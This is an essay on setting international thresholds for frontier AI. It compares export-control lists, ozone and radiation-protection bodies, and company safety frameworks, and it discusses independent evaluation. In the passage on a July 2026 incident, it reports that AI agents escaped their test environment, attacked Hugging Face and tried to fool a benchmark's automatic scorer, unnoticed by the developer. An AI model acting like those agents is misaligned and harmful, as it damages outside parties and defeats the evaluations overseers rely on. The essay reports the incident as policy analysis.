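CSIS reports that adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company estimates that the length of task AI can complete reliably doubles about every four months. If both figures hold:

36 months ÷ 4 months = 9 doublings

2⁹ = 512

If models could do 12-hour tasks when a government proposed an entry, they could do tasks of about 6,100 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work, by the time the members adopted it. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, task length would grow by a factor of about 35 over the same delay.

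The trend may not continue. Anthropic acknowledges that shortages of chips or electricity could slow it and that research judgement might not improve with scale, though it considers a stall unlikely. But Anthropic sells these models, which gives it a reason to expect progress. A model that can handle tasks 500 times longer is not necessarily 500 times more dangerous.

Faster bodies would struggle too. A list that changes once a year leaves time for three doublings, or a factor of eight, between changes. In the early 1990s, the ozone treaty took about 22 months to go from a scientific finding to a binding cut, which would leave time for five and a half doublings, or a factor of about 45.

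Writing agreed changes into national law adds to the delay. Wassenaar's members agreed on a set of changes in December 2014, and American regulators published them in May 2015 (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments*, 2015). In October 2020 the United States issued controls on six emerging technologies, nearly two years after it first asked for comments. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2020) suggested that officials may have waited partly to get the multilateral groups to adopt the controls first.

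Frontier AI also lacks a stable scientific consensus, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the pace of the technology. JECFA could wait for a two-year feeding study in rats before setting a limit, but an AI panel that waited for scientific consensus might never set one.

One remedy is to define the legal limit by harm rather than by test scores. California and New York already define catastrophic risk by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage. Those figures will mean much the same in 2029, so only the tests need updating, though somebody still has to decide which test results indicate a catastrophic risk.

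A standing panel could update the tests. The ICRP cut its limit for the lens of the eye at a single meeting, partly because its members were already in place. An AI panel that met monthly could replace a test soon after models learned to cheat on it. But the panel would have to find enough specialists who don't work for the companies, and its choice of tests would largely determine how strict the law was.

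Governments could also adopt interim limits. In *AI risk thresholds*, a paper for the 2025 Paris summit, the European research group Centre for Future Generations (CFG) urged governments to start with rough descriptions of dangerous capabilities and revise them as evidence improved. According to CSIS, EU ministers discussed a similar idea for export controls in 2024 and asked for further analysis of a law that would allow new items to be added temporarily to the common list.

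Finally, a limit could expire automatically unless the panel renewed it, as the European securities regulator's bans on short selling do after three months. This would stop old thresholds from lingering, but if renewal needed consensus, a member who opposed any limit could end a threshold by withholding agreement. A law could guard against that by imposing a stricter rule when a threshold expired, such as case-by-case approval of new models, so that companies would want the panel to finish its work.

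### Experts who need an invitation

The engineers on the ozone panels came from many companies, so they could check one another's claims about what was feasible. By contrast, a handful of companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models. Each knows its own models best, so engineers at Google, for example, can't check OpenAI's claims about an unreleased model.

JECFA depends on manufacturers for its data too, but a manufacturer that wants a new additive approved has to supply the studies. METR has no such leverage over AI companies. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information, and the review did not lead it to change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on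 non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

OpenAI gave outsiders closer access after an incident in July 2026, when agents it was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had reported in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They took no payment, though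 they used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

The access let the reviewers correct the public account. News reports had commonly said the attack was meant to steal the benchmark's answers. The reviewers found that the agents could already generate the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

OpenAI still set the terms of the review, which excluded the company's own investigation, its plans to fix the problems, and earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR reported that, apart from the omissions it had noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The reviewers stood by their findings but admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. OpenAI did not publish the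 exact prompt it had given the agents, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

Financially, these reviewers were at least as independent as ICRP, which accepts donations from the nuclear industry. But they needed the company's permission, and the next company could refuse. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, required by law if necessary. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

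### Vetoes, costs and inspections

A national agency can set an AI threshold without asking other countries, but an international body would have to deal with vetoes. Russia, for example, belongs to three of the multilateral export control groups (Wolf and Weinstein, 2022). Majority voting would solve only part of the problem, because outvoted countries could still leave. The ozone treaty could bind reluctant countries because leaving would have meant losing trade in the controlled chemicals. The United States and China produce most of the leading AI models, so other countries have less to withhold from them.

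The US federal government has no plans to enforce thresholds. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, but according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and even an inspector with full access could not tell whether a company had broken such a promise. The scores measure written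 commitments rather than conduct, and some companies have since revised their frameworks.

The same study suggests that companies could promise more. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. But many of those commitments concern procedures, such as audits and clear responsibility for decisions. Holding back a finished model costs far more, especially if a competitor releases a similar one. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its precautions will protect society only if other developers take similar ones, as Anterola and colleagues note.

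A clear limit can help companies too. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) calls export controls a "trade enabler", partly because a licence gives a company political cover if a buyer later misuses its product. A developer whose model tested below an agreed threshold could release it with similar confidence.

Checking compliance is hard because most breaches would happen on a company's own computers. OpenAI did not notice that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Forlini reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI found evidence of its own agents' involvement on 20 July. Hugging Face could detect the attack from outside OpenAI, much as air samples revealed the unreported CFC-11. But a model that crosses a capability threshold leaves no such trace outside the company. Inspectors could not determine a finished model's capabilities by counting chips.

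### Early radiation protection or export control

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the precedents researchers have used for AI, from the civil aviation body to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Several proposals would combine parts of different institutions. Two comparisons are especially useful for setting thresholds because they lead to different advice.

In the 1930s, radiation protection experts set limits before they had good data. The 1934 limit was about 25 times today's, but it gave doctors a reason to measure exposure and a number to correct. If they had waited for reliable estimates of cancer risk, they would have gone without a limit for decades. CFG makes a similar argument for AI, noting that experts in radiology and food safety set interim limits by consensus when data were scarce. On this view, the three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol justify improving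 the measurement but not delaying a limit. Wassenaar's members likewise replaced their first measure of computing power when it stopped working.

The comparison is weaker on learning from mistakes. Radiation injured people a few at a time, and each case added to the evidence. Some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, as Stelling and colleagues point out, so there might be no chance to correct a first limit that was 25 times too loose. This is a reason to start with a strict limit. The early radiologists also had a personal interest in protection, because they were losing fingers to radiation.

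The case for comparing AI with export control starts from rivalry between states. ICRP's system spread so widely partly because a country that protects its X-ray staff gives its rivals no advantage. Halting a country's most capable AI model, however, may give a rival a commercial or military lead. Governments in that position are likely to keep test results secret, send specialists who speak for the state, and make agreements only with allies. This can lead to an arrangement like Wassenaar, whose members cannot make one another comply and struggle to agree on much beyond items such as fissile material and stealth technology, according to CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*.

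AI may be even harder to control than the goods on those lists. Evans explains that export control assumes governments can define an item, know whom to keep it from and control its movement. All three assumptions are weaker for AI, because models are hard to classify and easy to copy, and the person who misuses one may live in the country that built it. This suggests that governments should control chips, work with the few countries that make them, and expect little from a worldwide panel.

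But rivals can cooperate when they share a fear. Russia, China and the United States have all accepted longer nuclear lists because none of them wants another country to get the bomb. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) claims that the leading states already largely agree that frontier AI could threaten national security. It is less clear whether they fear the technology more than falling behind in it.

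Whether limits on frontier AI are more like radiation limits or arms control depends on the threshold. A government has reason to stop its own companies' models from helping a novice make a pathogen, even if its rivals do nothing, because its own citizens could be the victims. Governments could adopt that kind of limit on expert advice, as they did with radiation limits. A halt to AI systems that build their own successors is closer to arms control, because each government would want proof that its rivals had stopped too. An expert panel could not provide that proof without a right to inspect.
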